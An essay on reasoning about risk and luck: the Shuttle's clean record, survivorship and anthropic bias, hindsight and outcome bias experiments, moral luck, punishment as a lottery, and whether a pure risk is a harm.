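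In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer who looked up the history of solid-fuel rockets found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100 for each of the Shuttle's two boosters, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

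The clean record could not settle this disagreement. Over its whole career the Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster, Challenger's and, in 2003, Columbia's. If the chance of a loss had been the same on every flight, these would have been the probabilities of the early record and of the final one:

| Chance of a loss per flight | No loss in the first 24 flights | At least two losses in 135 flights |
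|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |

Someone who thought before the first launch that the engineers' and the managers' figures were equally likely to be right should have given the managers' figure a probability of only 56 per cent after 24 safe flights. After the loss of Challenger, they should have lowered it to about 0.1 per cent.

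On several of the safe flights, hot gas had eaten into the O-rings, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replies that surviving the first pull in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. He compares the officials' reasoning to claiming a safety factor of three for a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The designers never intended the beam to crack, so the crack means they have misunderstood something, and nobody can be sure that the next one will stop at the same depth.

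Whenever a crew came home safely after a flight with a damaged seal, NASA had slight evidence of safety but much stronger evidence of danger, because a critical part had not worked as designed. Officials paid too much attention to the safe return. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process "normalization of deviance," in which people see a fault so often without a disaster that they come to treat it as normal.

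Harry Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, traces NASA's overconfidence to the Moon landings. One analysis gave Apollo a less than 5 per cent chance of success, and NASA's administrator stopped such work because he feared the numbers would do irreparable harm. When Apollo then succeeded, people at NASA concluded that risk calculations were too pessimistic. Repeated success was good evidence against a forecast of almost certain failure for Apollo, but the Shuttle was a different vehicle, with its crew sitting beside the rockets instead of above them and no way to escape during launch. When an early study found that boosters of this type had failed about once in 40 launches, NASA assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000 instead. Officials who cited their record of successful crewed flights were ignoring the boosters' worse record.

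Near the end of the programme, NASA recalculated the risk of the early flights using what it had learned in thirty years. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites the newspaper *Florida Today* for the results, which put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. If these figures are right, even the engineers had been far too optimistic. At the newspaper's rates, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. It may well have been that lucky, but such a low chance is also a mild reason to suspect that the recalculated risks are too high.

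*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), NASA's paper on the recalculation, reports that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after events such as Challenger and Columbia had made those causes obvious. The risk could also rise unnoticed. Benjamin and colleagues describe how NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a government directive. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80 per cent. Shuttles continued to land safely for years, until a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

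The Shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told the newspaper that there had been "no way to know at the time" how great the risk was. He is partly right, because Benjamin's group estimates that just before Challenger the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. But if the risk was 1 in 10, that analysis would have given about 1 in 50, which is still two thousand times the managers' figure. NASA could therefore have known in 1985 that the managers' figure was far too low, though not by how much.

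### Missing witnesses

When David Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to colleagues who had spent twenty or thirty years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. Gee and Greenberg call this reasoning the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the people who would have shown the danger were dead or too ill to come. Deane described the same mistake in 1898. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only reliable statistics could prove the harm. Producing those statistics requires listing everyone who started work in a given year and finding out what happened to each of them.

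Nobody would be left to record a harm that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this distorts our estimates of how often asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and similar catastrophes happen. People can only live on a planet where no past catastrophe has wiped out all life, however often that happens elsewhere. They argue that anyone who relies on the observed frequency of these catastrophes will therefore systematically underestimate the true frequency. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be around to observe.

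An example shows what is right about this argument and what is missing from it. Suppose that before each generation on some planet there is an unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that each eruption has an even chance of ending all life. Jack, who belongs to the hundredth generation, finds traces of ten eruptions, all of which life survived. The observed rate is 10 per cent per generation. But planets with frequent eruptions mostly don't survive, and those that do have had unusually few. If the true chance were 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent, the planets that survived a hundred generations would still show only ten eruptions on average. Given that Jack's planet has survived, his record is about six times as likely if the true chance is 18 per cent as if it is 10 per cent.

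Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this reasoning but points out that survival is also evidence. At 10 per cent, a planet's probability of surviving a hundred generations is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. At 18 per cent, it is only about 0.007 per cent. Survival is therefore about 80 times as likely at 10 per cent, which more than outweighs the 6 to 1 in favour of 18 per cent. Jack ends up favouring 10 per cent by about 13 to 1, exactly as he would if he had tossed a coin a hundred times and seen ten heads.

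The dispute is over whether Jack may count his survival as evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that observers will always find that their own species has survived, however frequent catastrophes are. Thomas answers with an example. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally she learns nothing from this about whether the pond contains small fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small ones, even though she could not have caught one in either case. The test is whether the facts she has, including facts about the net, are more probable under one hypothesis than another. By that test Jack's survival counts as evidence, because a planet is much more likely to reach a hundredth generation if eruptions are rare.

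*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Someone might start by thinking it equally likely that humanity's chance of surviving it was 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Because humanity survived, they should lower the probability of the 1 per cent hypothesis from 50 per cent to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), or 1.1 per cent.

Survival is still weak evidence about new dangers because the record is short. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for at least 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the yearly chance that one of these wipes us out is probably below 1 in 60,000. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. By the same rule, eighty years without extinction show only that the yearly chance of nuclear weapons wiping us out is probably below about 4 per cent.

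### The year 2000 bug

When a precaution works, the harm that would have shown it was needed never happens. People often call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists use that name for something else. For example, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared that these programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and little went wrong when the date came. Some people concluded that the danger had been imaginary, and others that the repairs had worked.

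A quiet January was likely under both views, so it barely helps us choose between them. It is evidence only against a third possibility, that the danger was serious and the repairs were poor.

Tests and comparisons can give better evidence of the risk from the year 2000 bug than a clean record does. Before repairing a system, a company could set the clock forward on a copy of it. If the payroll program crashed, the danger to that program was real, even if the new year passed quietly. Investigators could also compare organisations that made repairs with similar ones that didn't. If both did equally well, the repairs were probably unnecessary for systems of that kind, though a comparison of small shops would be weak evidence about power stations. Neither method shows how far the failures would have spread from one system to another, so people can agree that the bug was real and still disagree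 about whether it justified the expense.

A record made under a precaution is good evidence about the risk with that precaution in place. Suppose the city makes all its delivery robots keep to walking pace, and a thousand fleets together then injure one person in a year instead of the expected ten. The official can be fairly confident that slow robots are safer than she thought. But if a firm cites this record as a reason to abolish the speed limit, its argument is weak, because the record covers only robots moving at walking pace.

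### When a clean record should count

A clean record still deserves a lot of weight when the harm would have been frequent, prompt and visible. Suppose doctors suspect that a new painkiller gives 1 patient in 50 a rash within a day. They examine 1,000 patients the day after the first dose and find no rashes. If the suspicion were correct, the chance of finding none would be 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so the doctors can drop it. If they had waited for patients to complain, and only one in ten of those with a rash did so, the chance of receiving no complaints would be about 14 per cent, and they would need to keep looking.

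Even the Shuttle's first 24 flights had some value as evidence. If each had carried a 1 in 5 chance of disaster, NASA would have had less than a 0.5 per cent chance of completing them all, so its managers could reasonably rule out a risk that high. Feynman adds that unless the risk of disaster is tiny, troubles and near failures usually come first, and statisticians can count those. *NASA Revisits Space Shuttle Close Calls* describes some near failures, including a fuel fire during a landing in 1983 and a launch pad fire in 1984 with six astronauts aboard. If the Shuttle had flown 24 times without fires or damaged seals, the managers' confidence would have been easier to defend.

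People who warn of a danger despite a clean record should therefore say when, and in whom, they expect the harm to appear. Among American asbestos workers, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. If a doctor had predicted this in advance and the dust had been harmless, the asbestos companies could have disproved the prediction by showing that there was no excess after 25 years. They could never have disproved it if the doctor had kept moving the predicted deaths to the next decade.

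## Should a decision be judged more harshly because it ended badly?

The NASA managers who approved Shuttle flights with damaged seals seemed to be doing their jobs well until the Challenger disaster made them seem reckless. This change of opinion was partly justified, because investigators then found out what the managers had known. But people may also judge the decision to launch Challenger more harshly than an equally risky decision that ended well a few months earlier, simply because seven astronauts died.

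Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once it has happened. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly, even when they know how likely that outcome was.

### Knowing how it ended

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. He did not tell some students how the event ended. He told each of the others that one of the four endings had happened, which was false for most of them. All the students then used the account to estimate how probable each ending had been.

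On average, students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions with 80 to 100 students in each. He reported 24 endings, and every one seemed more probable to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also affected which facts students considered relevant. Those who thought the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

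Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The average rise was still 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed what people who didn't know the ending had answered, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Someone who makes this mistake about a real decision will think the people in charge saw the danger coming, or should have.

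But some rise in the estimate can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth such war, the judge may reasonably raise the estimate of their chances in such wars. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019). People are often unsure how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion. Since evidence tends to point towards the truth, learning that the conclusion is true gives them a reason to think the evidence supported it more strongly than they had realised.

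The probabilities that Fischhoff's students gave the four endings had to add up to 100 per cent, so the average ending started at 25 per cent. It rose to about 36 per cent when students were told it had happened. Bayes' rule justifies that rise for a student who thinks the account is equally likely to support a probability of 8.5 per cent or 41.5 per cent for that ending. That is a lot of doubt about a 150-word account, but it isn't absurd. The experiments therefore show that people use the outcome to judge what was foreseeable, but they don't prove that people use it too much.

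Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect size (d) of 0.60, meaning the averages differed by 0.60 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

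### A flood in Duluth

Courts that decide negligence cases have to judge a precaution after it has failed or after someone has left it out. In American law, a common test for carelessness comes from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. P has to be the probability before the accident.

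Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply this rule in hindsight. They played a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. In one version, a Duluth planning committee was deciding whether to hire someone to watch a new drawbridge through the winter, for $100,000 a year. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge and nobody raised the bridge, the river could flood and do $1 million of damage. The students had to support the precaution if they thought the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent a year. In the other version, the city had not hired anyone, a flood had damaged a bakery, and its owner was suing. The witnesses gave nearly the same evidence, and the judge told the students to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

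Of the 25 students who had to decide without knowing there would be a flood, 6 (24 per cent) wanted the city to take the precaution. Of the 51 who knew the flood had happened, 29 (57 per cent) found the city liable for not taking it. The judge warned about half of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of them found the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the rest.

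We can't tell from the gap alone which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the students who judged before the flood were too relaxed. But one witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years. If a flood could happen only in such a year, its yearly probability was at most 5/60, or 8.3 per cent. Counting the year of the flood, it would be 6/61, or 9.8 per cent. On that reading of the evidence, the city should have won in either case, though a juror might reasonably think the new bridge could cause floods at lower water levels too.

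The experiment has other weaknesses. The students decided alone, not as a jury, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. Many of their estimates were 5 or 15 per cent, just below or above the 10 per cent threshold, so some students may have decided who should win and then picked a figure to match. But professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 article in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan report evidence of it in judges who assessed negligence.

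### One operation with two endings

Hedden's defence works only for people who are unsure about the probability, and Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told their participants the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable. In one case, a 55-year-old man has to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated this decision twice, some way apart in the questionnaire, once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died. In two further versions, the patient made the decision himself.

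Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. These are the average ratings from both experiments:

| Who decided | Experiment | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| Doctor | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
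| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect was probably larger in 2023 because nobody saw both endings. The students in 1988 saw both, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

The two experiments gave different results on whether people think it is a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, although it had affected their ratings. In the 2023 experiment, most participants said they should take the outcome into account, and only 44 said they shouldn't. Some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which a doctor should consider before operating. Only about one in six participants mentioned the outcome when explaining their ratings.

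Rating a decision by its outcome is hard to defend, even if most people approve of it. Suppose another patient arrives the next day with the same condition and the same 8 per cent risk. Someone who rated the first doctor's decision lower because the patient died must either advise against an operation they would otherwise have recommended, or admit that their rating is no guide to what a doctor should do.

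Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with money. Forty students rated a man who could choose between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, his rating for choosing the gamble was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The students also thought worse of people who took the safer option if the riskier one would have paid off.

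In their last experiment, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. The 111 participants imagined that another student was drawing cards for both of them, and that each red card won them $20 apiece. One deck was half red and half black, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card but is a mistake after a red one, because the unknown deck then probably contains more red cards than black. If all mixes were equally likely at first, the chance of drawing another red from it is 2 in 3. Yet when both draws won, which meant the switch was a mistake, 13 participants became more willing to let this student choose for them again, and only one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less, although the switch had been sensible.

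### When a bad ending is evidence of a bad decision

The participants in these experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Outside the laboratory, the person judging a decision usually knows less than the person who made it. Baron and Hershey call what only the decision-maker knew "actor information", and accept that an outcome can be a reasonable clue to it.

Suppose 1 in 10 drivers on a road at night is drunk, and a drunk driver is ten times as likely as a sober one to kill a pedestrian. If the police know only that a driver has killed a pedestrian, the probability that he was drunk is (0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or 53 per cent. They are right to suspect him more than a driver who got home safely. But if a reliable blood test then shows that he was sober, the death is no longer a reason to think he had been drinking.

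A bad outcome is stronger evidence of a bad decision when careful people rarely have the same outcome. Suppose a doctor who chooses patients badly for bypass surgery loses 12 per cent of them, and a doctor who chooses well loses 8 per cent. One death then multiplies the odds that the doctor chose badly by only 1.5. A clamp left inside a patient is much stronger evidence of carelessness, because surgeons who count their instruments hardly ever leave one behind.

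Outcomes are also harder to fake than accounts of what someone was thinking. A company may have reason to exaggerate how careful it was, and Baron and Hershey think judging by results is especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive. So it makes sense to begin an inquiry after an accident. But once investigators have the memos and test results, they should judge the decision by those.

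An organisation that investigates only after accidents will miss careless people who were lucky. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people working for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which only chance prevented failure. They rated the manager with the near miss much like the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. A near miss can reveal a bad decision as clearly as an accident does, so the organisation could have learned from the manager's mistake without suffering a failure.

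People who treat a near miss as a success also tend to take more risk afterwards. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate a danger when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from a 1978 study, which suggest that people spared flood damage by luck became more willing to let their insurance lapse. A flood that stopped at the doorstep only because the wind changed is a reason to renew the insurance, because it is a warning, as the Shuttle's damaged seals were.

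### Two drunk drivers

None of this settles whether two people who took the same risk can deserve different amounts of blame. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) describes Sally and John, who both drive home drunk. Sally hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car, while John gets home without incident. We can assume they drank the same amount, drove equally badly and were equally likely to kill someone.

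The modern debate about such cases began in 1976, when the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called *Moral Luck*. Nagel points to a conflict in how we ordinarily judge people. We think people are to blame only for what they can control, and Sally had no more control than John over whether a child would be in the road. Yet we would blame her for a death and him only for drunk driving. Nagel doesn't think we can simply give up either view. If we stopped blaming people for anything that depended on luck, we would also have to ignore the situations they happened to face and the characters they happened to have, and he fears we would then have nothing left to blame them for.

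Williams was more interested in how people see their own actions. He describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a passer-by won't, and may want to make amends. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. The description is convincing, and it doesn't imply that outcomes increase blame, since the driver isn't to blame at all.

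Williams also suggests that some decisions can be justified only by their results. His example is a version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti when he cannot know whether he can become a great artist. Williams thinks Gauguin has no justification if he fails. Success may give him one, though his family needn't accept it. A decision analyst would reply that Gauguin took the same gamble with his family's welfare whether or not he succeeded. His paintings give the rest of us a reason to be glad he went, which is different from a reason to think he decided well.

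### Do people really blame Sally more?

Nagel's puzzle assumes that people blame Sally more even when they know that John did exactly the same thing. Kneer and Machery tested this with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, Anna's son drowns. In the other, Beth's son is still standing where she left him. The 196 people who each read only one version judged Anna more harshly on wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment. Another 95 people read both. In comparisons like this, the vast majority judged the two mothers equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong, though their judgments about punishment depended more on the outcome.

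Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), ran ten further experiments with 2,043 people. In the first, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier and spends the flood protection budget on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. The 169 participants each read one ending, and those who read about the flood blamed the farmer more (d = 0.70) and gave her a harsher punishment (d = 1.18). When 84 other people compared two such farmers side by side, the effects fell to 0.49 and 0.63. More than 60 per cent of them blamed the two farmers equally, but only 49 per cent gave them equal punishments.

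The participants who read a single ending seem to have blamed the unlucky farmer more because they thought she had taken a greater risk. Their judgements of what she had reason to expect and whether she should have known of the danger statistically accounted for the whole effect of the outcome on blame, but only about a third of its effect on punishment. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that outcomes affect blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, but also affect punishment directly.

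Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't really think blame depends on the outcome, and that hindsight bias misleads them when they see only one case. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less secure because someone who reasoned perfectly would behave the same way. If you read only that the river flooded, you can reasonably infer that a flood was fairly likely. If you read about two farms in exactly the same position, only one of which flooded, you know that the probability was the same for both. The side-by-side comparison therefore removes a sound inference as well as a biased one.

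Kneer and Machery go too far when they say that Nagel's puzzle does not arise. A substantial minority in the farmer experiment still blamed the unlucky farmer more when they compared both cases. Philosophers can also ask whether that minority is right.

A court usually has only one case to judge, so Kneer and Skoczeń looked for ways to reduce the effect of the outcome. They asked 175 people to estimate the probability of a flood before learning the outcome. The outcome still had a medium-sized effect on their later estimates and on blame. Asking participants to think about other possible outcomes helped somewhat. Having an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand worked best, and courts sometimes already do this.

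### Can the death add to her blame?

Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), denies that Sally is more to blame than John. He distinguishes between how many things people are to blame for and how much they are to blame. Sally is to blame for drunk driving and for a child's death, and John only for drunk driving, so she is to blame for more things but not to a greater degree. This explains why it is natural to say "she is to blame for the child's death" even if she is no worse a person than John.

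In *The Case Against Moral Luck* (2007), David Enoch and Andrei Marmor also reject outcome luck. They argue that people confuse blameworthiness with other things that can depend on the outcome. For example, Sally may owe the child's family an apology and financial help, while John owes them nothing. We may also be right to expect her to feel terrible. None of this requires us to think she deserves more blame than John.

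Robert Hartman disagrees. His *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017) argues that anyone who denies that luck in outcomes affects blame will have trouble accepting that luck in circumstances does. Suppose that a third drinker, Tom, would have driven home too, but his car wouldn't start. Most people would blame Tom less than John, since Tom put nobody in danger. But the only difference between them is a flat battery, which neither controlled. If luck can make John more blameworthy than Tom, Hartman sees no good reason why it can't make Sally more blameworthy than John. Zimmerman avoids the inconsistency by accepting that Tom is as blameworthy as John, even though Tom isn't to blame for anything he did. Few people will want to accept this, because it would make everyone blameworthy for whatever they would freely have done in situations they never faced.

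A reasonable position between the two is to blame people for the risks they knowingly or carelessly take, but not to blame them more for what happens afterwards. Tom's case then differs from John's because the battery prevented Tom from doing something reckless. Sally's case is like John's because she had already made the same choice to drive drunk when the child stumbled into the road. This position still leaves some luck in morality, because luck affects which risks people get the chance to take.

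In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), Tony Honoré defends a different role for outcomes by comparing acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, so he thinks it is fair to hold them responsible when their actions turn out badly. Over a lifetime, most people with normal abilities gain more than they lose from this arrangement. Honoré adds that we couldn't think of ourselves as people with a history if none of the results of our actions counted as ours.

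Honoré distinguishes this "outcome responsibility" from blame and uses it to support strict liability, under which people must pay for some harms even if they were not at fault. It gives Sally a reason to answer for the child's death that John doesn't have. It could also give Alder a reason to pay the pedestrian's hospital bills, though the firm took no greater risk than Birch. The argument is weaker for people who rarely share in the gains. A courier on low wages who causes one serious accident may lose far more than all the credit he ever gets for safe deliveries, and it would be fairer to insure him than to tell him he lost a bet.

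### Punishment as a lottery

If Sally and John are equally blameworthy, it is hard to see why Sally should go to prison for years while John, if the police stop him at all, pays a fine and loses his licence. Lewis discusses this problem in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). His main example is attempted murder, which the law often punishes less severely than murder even when the victim survives only by luck.

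Lewis imagines a state that punishes everyone who attempts murder by having them draw straws. Whoever draws a short straw gets the heavy sentence, and the chance of drawing one equals the risk that the criminal imposed on the victim. Everyone who imposed the same risk therefore receives the same punishment, which is the same chance of a heavy sentence. Our actual practice can be seen as a lottery of this kind, with the victim's survival or death taking the place of the straws. If the lottery with straws would be just, then so is our practice, at least in this respect.

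Suppose that driving home as drunk as Sally and John were has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and that the punishment for killing someone this way is ten years in prison. Before they set off, each of them faces an expected sentence of 3,650 / 10,000 days, or about nine hours. Someone who drives drunk past a crowded school faces a longer expected sentence, because the chance of killing a child is higher. The state doesn't have to work out these probabilities, because people who drive more dangerously are more likely to kill someone and be punished for it.

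Sally and John have equal chances in the lottery before the event, but afterwards she is in prison for ten years and he is at home. People accept lotteries when only a few can receive a benefit or must bear a burden, as when an army needs a hundred conscripts from a town of a thousand young men. But a state can divide punishment up, for example by giving every drunk driver it catches a short sentence or a long driving ban. Sally can fairly ask why it chose to settle her sentence by chance. The state might answer that it can't catch everyone who drives home drunk, but it always investigates a death. That reason concerns the resources that enforcement requires, so a judge who sentences her on this basis shouldn't tell her that she behaved worse than John.

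The lottery may also be a poor deterrent. A driver who has got home safely twenty times is likely to feel the danger is small, as people did after near misses, and a remote chance of ten years in prison won't worry him much. Random breath tests followed by an immediate ban would give him a more familiar risk to consider, and they would catch John as well.

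## Is someone harmed by a risk that never comes true?

John, the drunk driver who got home safely, may have passed within inches of a pedestrian who never noticed his car. If she had noticed, she might have twisted an ankle jumping aside or slept badly for a week, and those would be ordinary harms. But her evening went just as it would have if he had taken a taxi. Philosophers call this a pure risk, because the harm never happened and she never knew about the danger. They disagree about whether John harmed her anyway.

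The answer could affect who receives compensation. Many people believe that victims of wrongdoing should be compensated only if they were harmed, as Rowe (2021) notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*. If a risk that never comes true is a harm, John may owe the pedestrian compensation.

### A gun that doesn't fire

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made cases of pure risk famous in the 1980s. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) illustrates the puzzle with a game of Russian roulette. A man puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper doesn't wake.

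The man did something wrong, and he seems to have wronged the sleeper in particular. A bystander could have used force to stop him, the state could punish him, and no amount of fun would have justified what he did. These are typical signs that someone has infringed another person's rights. The right most obviously at stake is the right not to be harmed, but the sleeper is unhurt. So either the risk itself harmed the sleeper, or people can have a right against something that does them no harm.

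### Is it bad for you to be at risk?

Most participants in this debate follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. This definition covers more than injury and damage.

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes such a risk makes them worse off. Suppose an airline neglects a faulty engine but the plane lands safely. The passengers would have preferred not to be in a group of travellers with a higher rate of fatal crashes. On her view, the airline harmed them by frustrating that preference.

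The philosopher Joseph Bowen objects to the desire-based view that frustrating a preference is bad for someone only if they care about the thing for its own sake. A man who wants snow only so that he can ski gains nothing if it snows and he stays at home. Similarly, most passengers want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid crashing, so on Bowen's account the risk isn't bad for them if they don't crash. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the desire-based view against such objections but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

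Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, denies that risk is a harm for a related reason. He thinks that only setbacks to core interests, such as those in life, health, dignity and freedom from severe pain, are harms. Our interest in not being at risk of injury is secondary, since we have it only because we have a core interest in not being injured. We could derive further interests in the same way, such as an interest in nobody doing things that might lead them to put us at risk. The further an interest is from a core interest, the stranger it sounds to call a setback to it a harm.

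John Oberdiek, whose account of risk depends on what a reasonable person would know, argues that imposing a risk may set back a core interest in having a good range of options, which people need to run their own lives. He compares it to laying a trap on a path, which removes the option of walking there safely even if nobody steps in it. This is plausible for a path, but Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, points out that someone might shoot at a person in a coma and miss. The victim had no options to lose, but the shot was no less serious.

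Placani's position is between Finkelstein's and Perry's. She considers only risks that someone imposes without consent and in order to cause harm. In her example, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, but a car blocks her view and she doesn't shoot. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off because her daughter has treated her as a target, which sets back her interest in dignity.

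Perry could accept this, since dignity is on his list of core interests and he allows that a risk may also set back one of those. But Rowe doubts that the risk itself does the harm. He imagines that Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who doesn't notice. She thinks she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. She insults Adam's dignity just as much as if the bullet were real, although he was never in danger. So Placani may have found a harm that often accompanies deliberate risks, rather than one that the risk itself does. Her argument also gives little help to people whose employers were merely careless, though she leaves open that careless risks might sometimes offend dignity too.

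### Deadly bingo

Rowe also uses the blank against the view that a risk can be harmful when it exists only relative to somebody's evidence. On Beth's evidence, Adam had a 1 in 6 chance of being shot, but her mistaken belief can't make his life go worse.

Objective risks need a different argument. Rowe imagines that Beth has a machine that holds twenty numbered lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. If the risk itself harms Adam, the harm must begin when Beth presses the start button, because before then there is no risk, and by the time number 13 comes out the gun is already firing.

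Now suppose someone who knows every relevant cause can predict with certainty that the machine won't draw number 13. Rowe asks what a guardian who had heard this prediction and cared only about Adam's interests would pay to have the machine switched off. The guardian would pay nothing, because removing the risk wouldn't benefit Adam. But if the risk were itself a harm, removing it would be worth something.

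In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024), Stefánsson replied that the prediction changes the example. He treats objective probability as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible. If a perfect prediction is possible, this reasoner would be certain that number 13 won't come up. Adam would then face no objective risk, so the case can't show that such risks are harmless. If a perfect prediction is impossible, Adam may well be at risk, and the guardian may have a reason to pay.

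Stefánsson adds that facts about the world determine this kind of risk, just as they determine temperature. Either can make it unsafe for someone to go for a run, whether or not she knows it.

This answers Rowe's argument, but it leaves fewer pure risks than we might expect. If perfect prediction is possible, any harm that never happens had a probability of zero all along. So a pure risk can harm someone only if even the best-informed reasoner would have been unsure whether the harm would happen.

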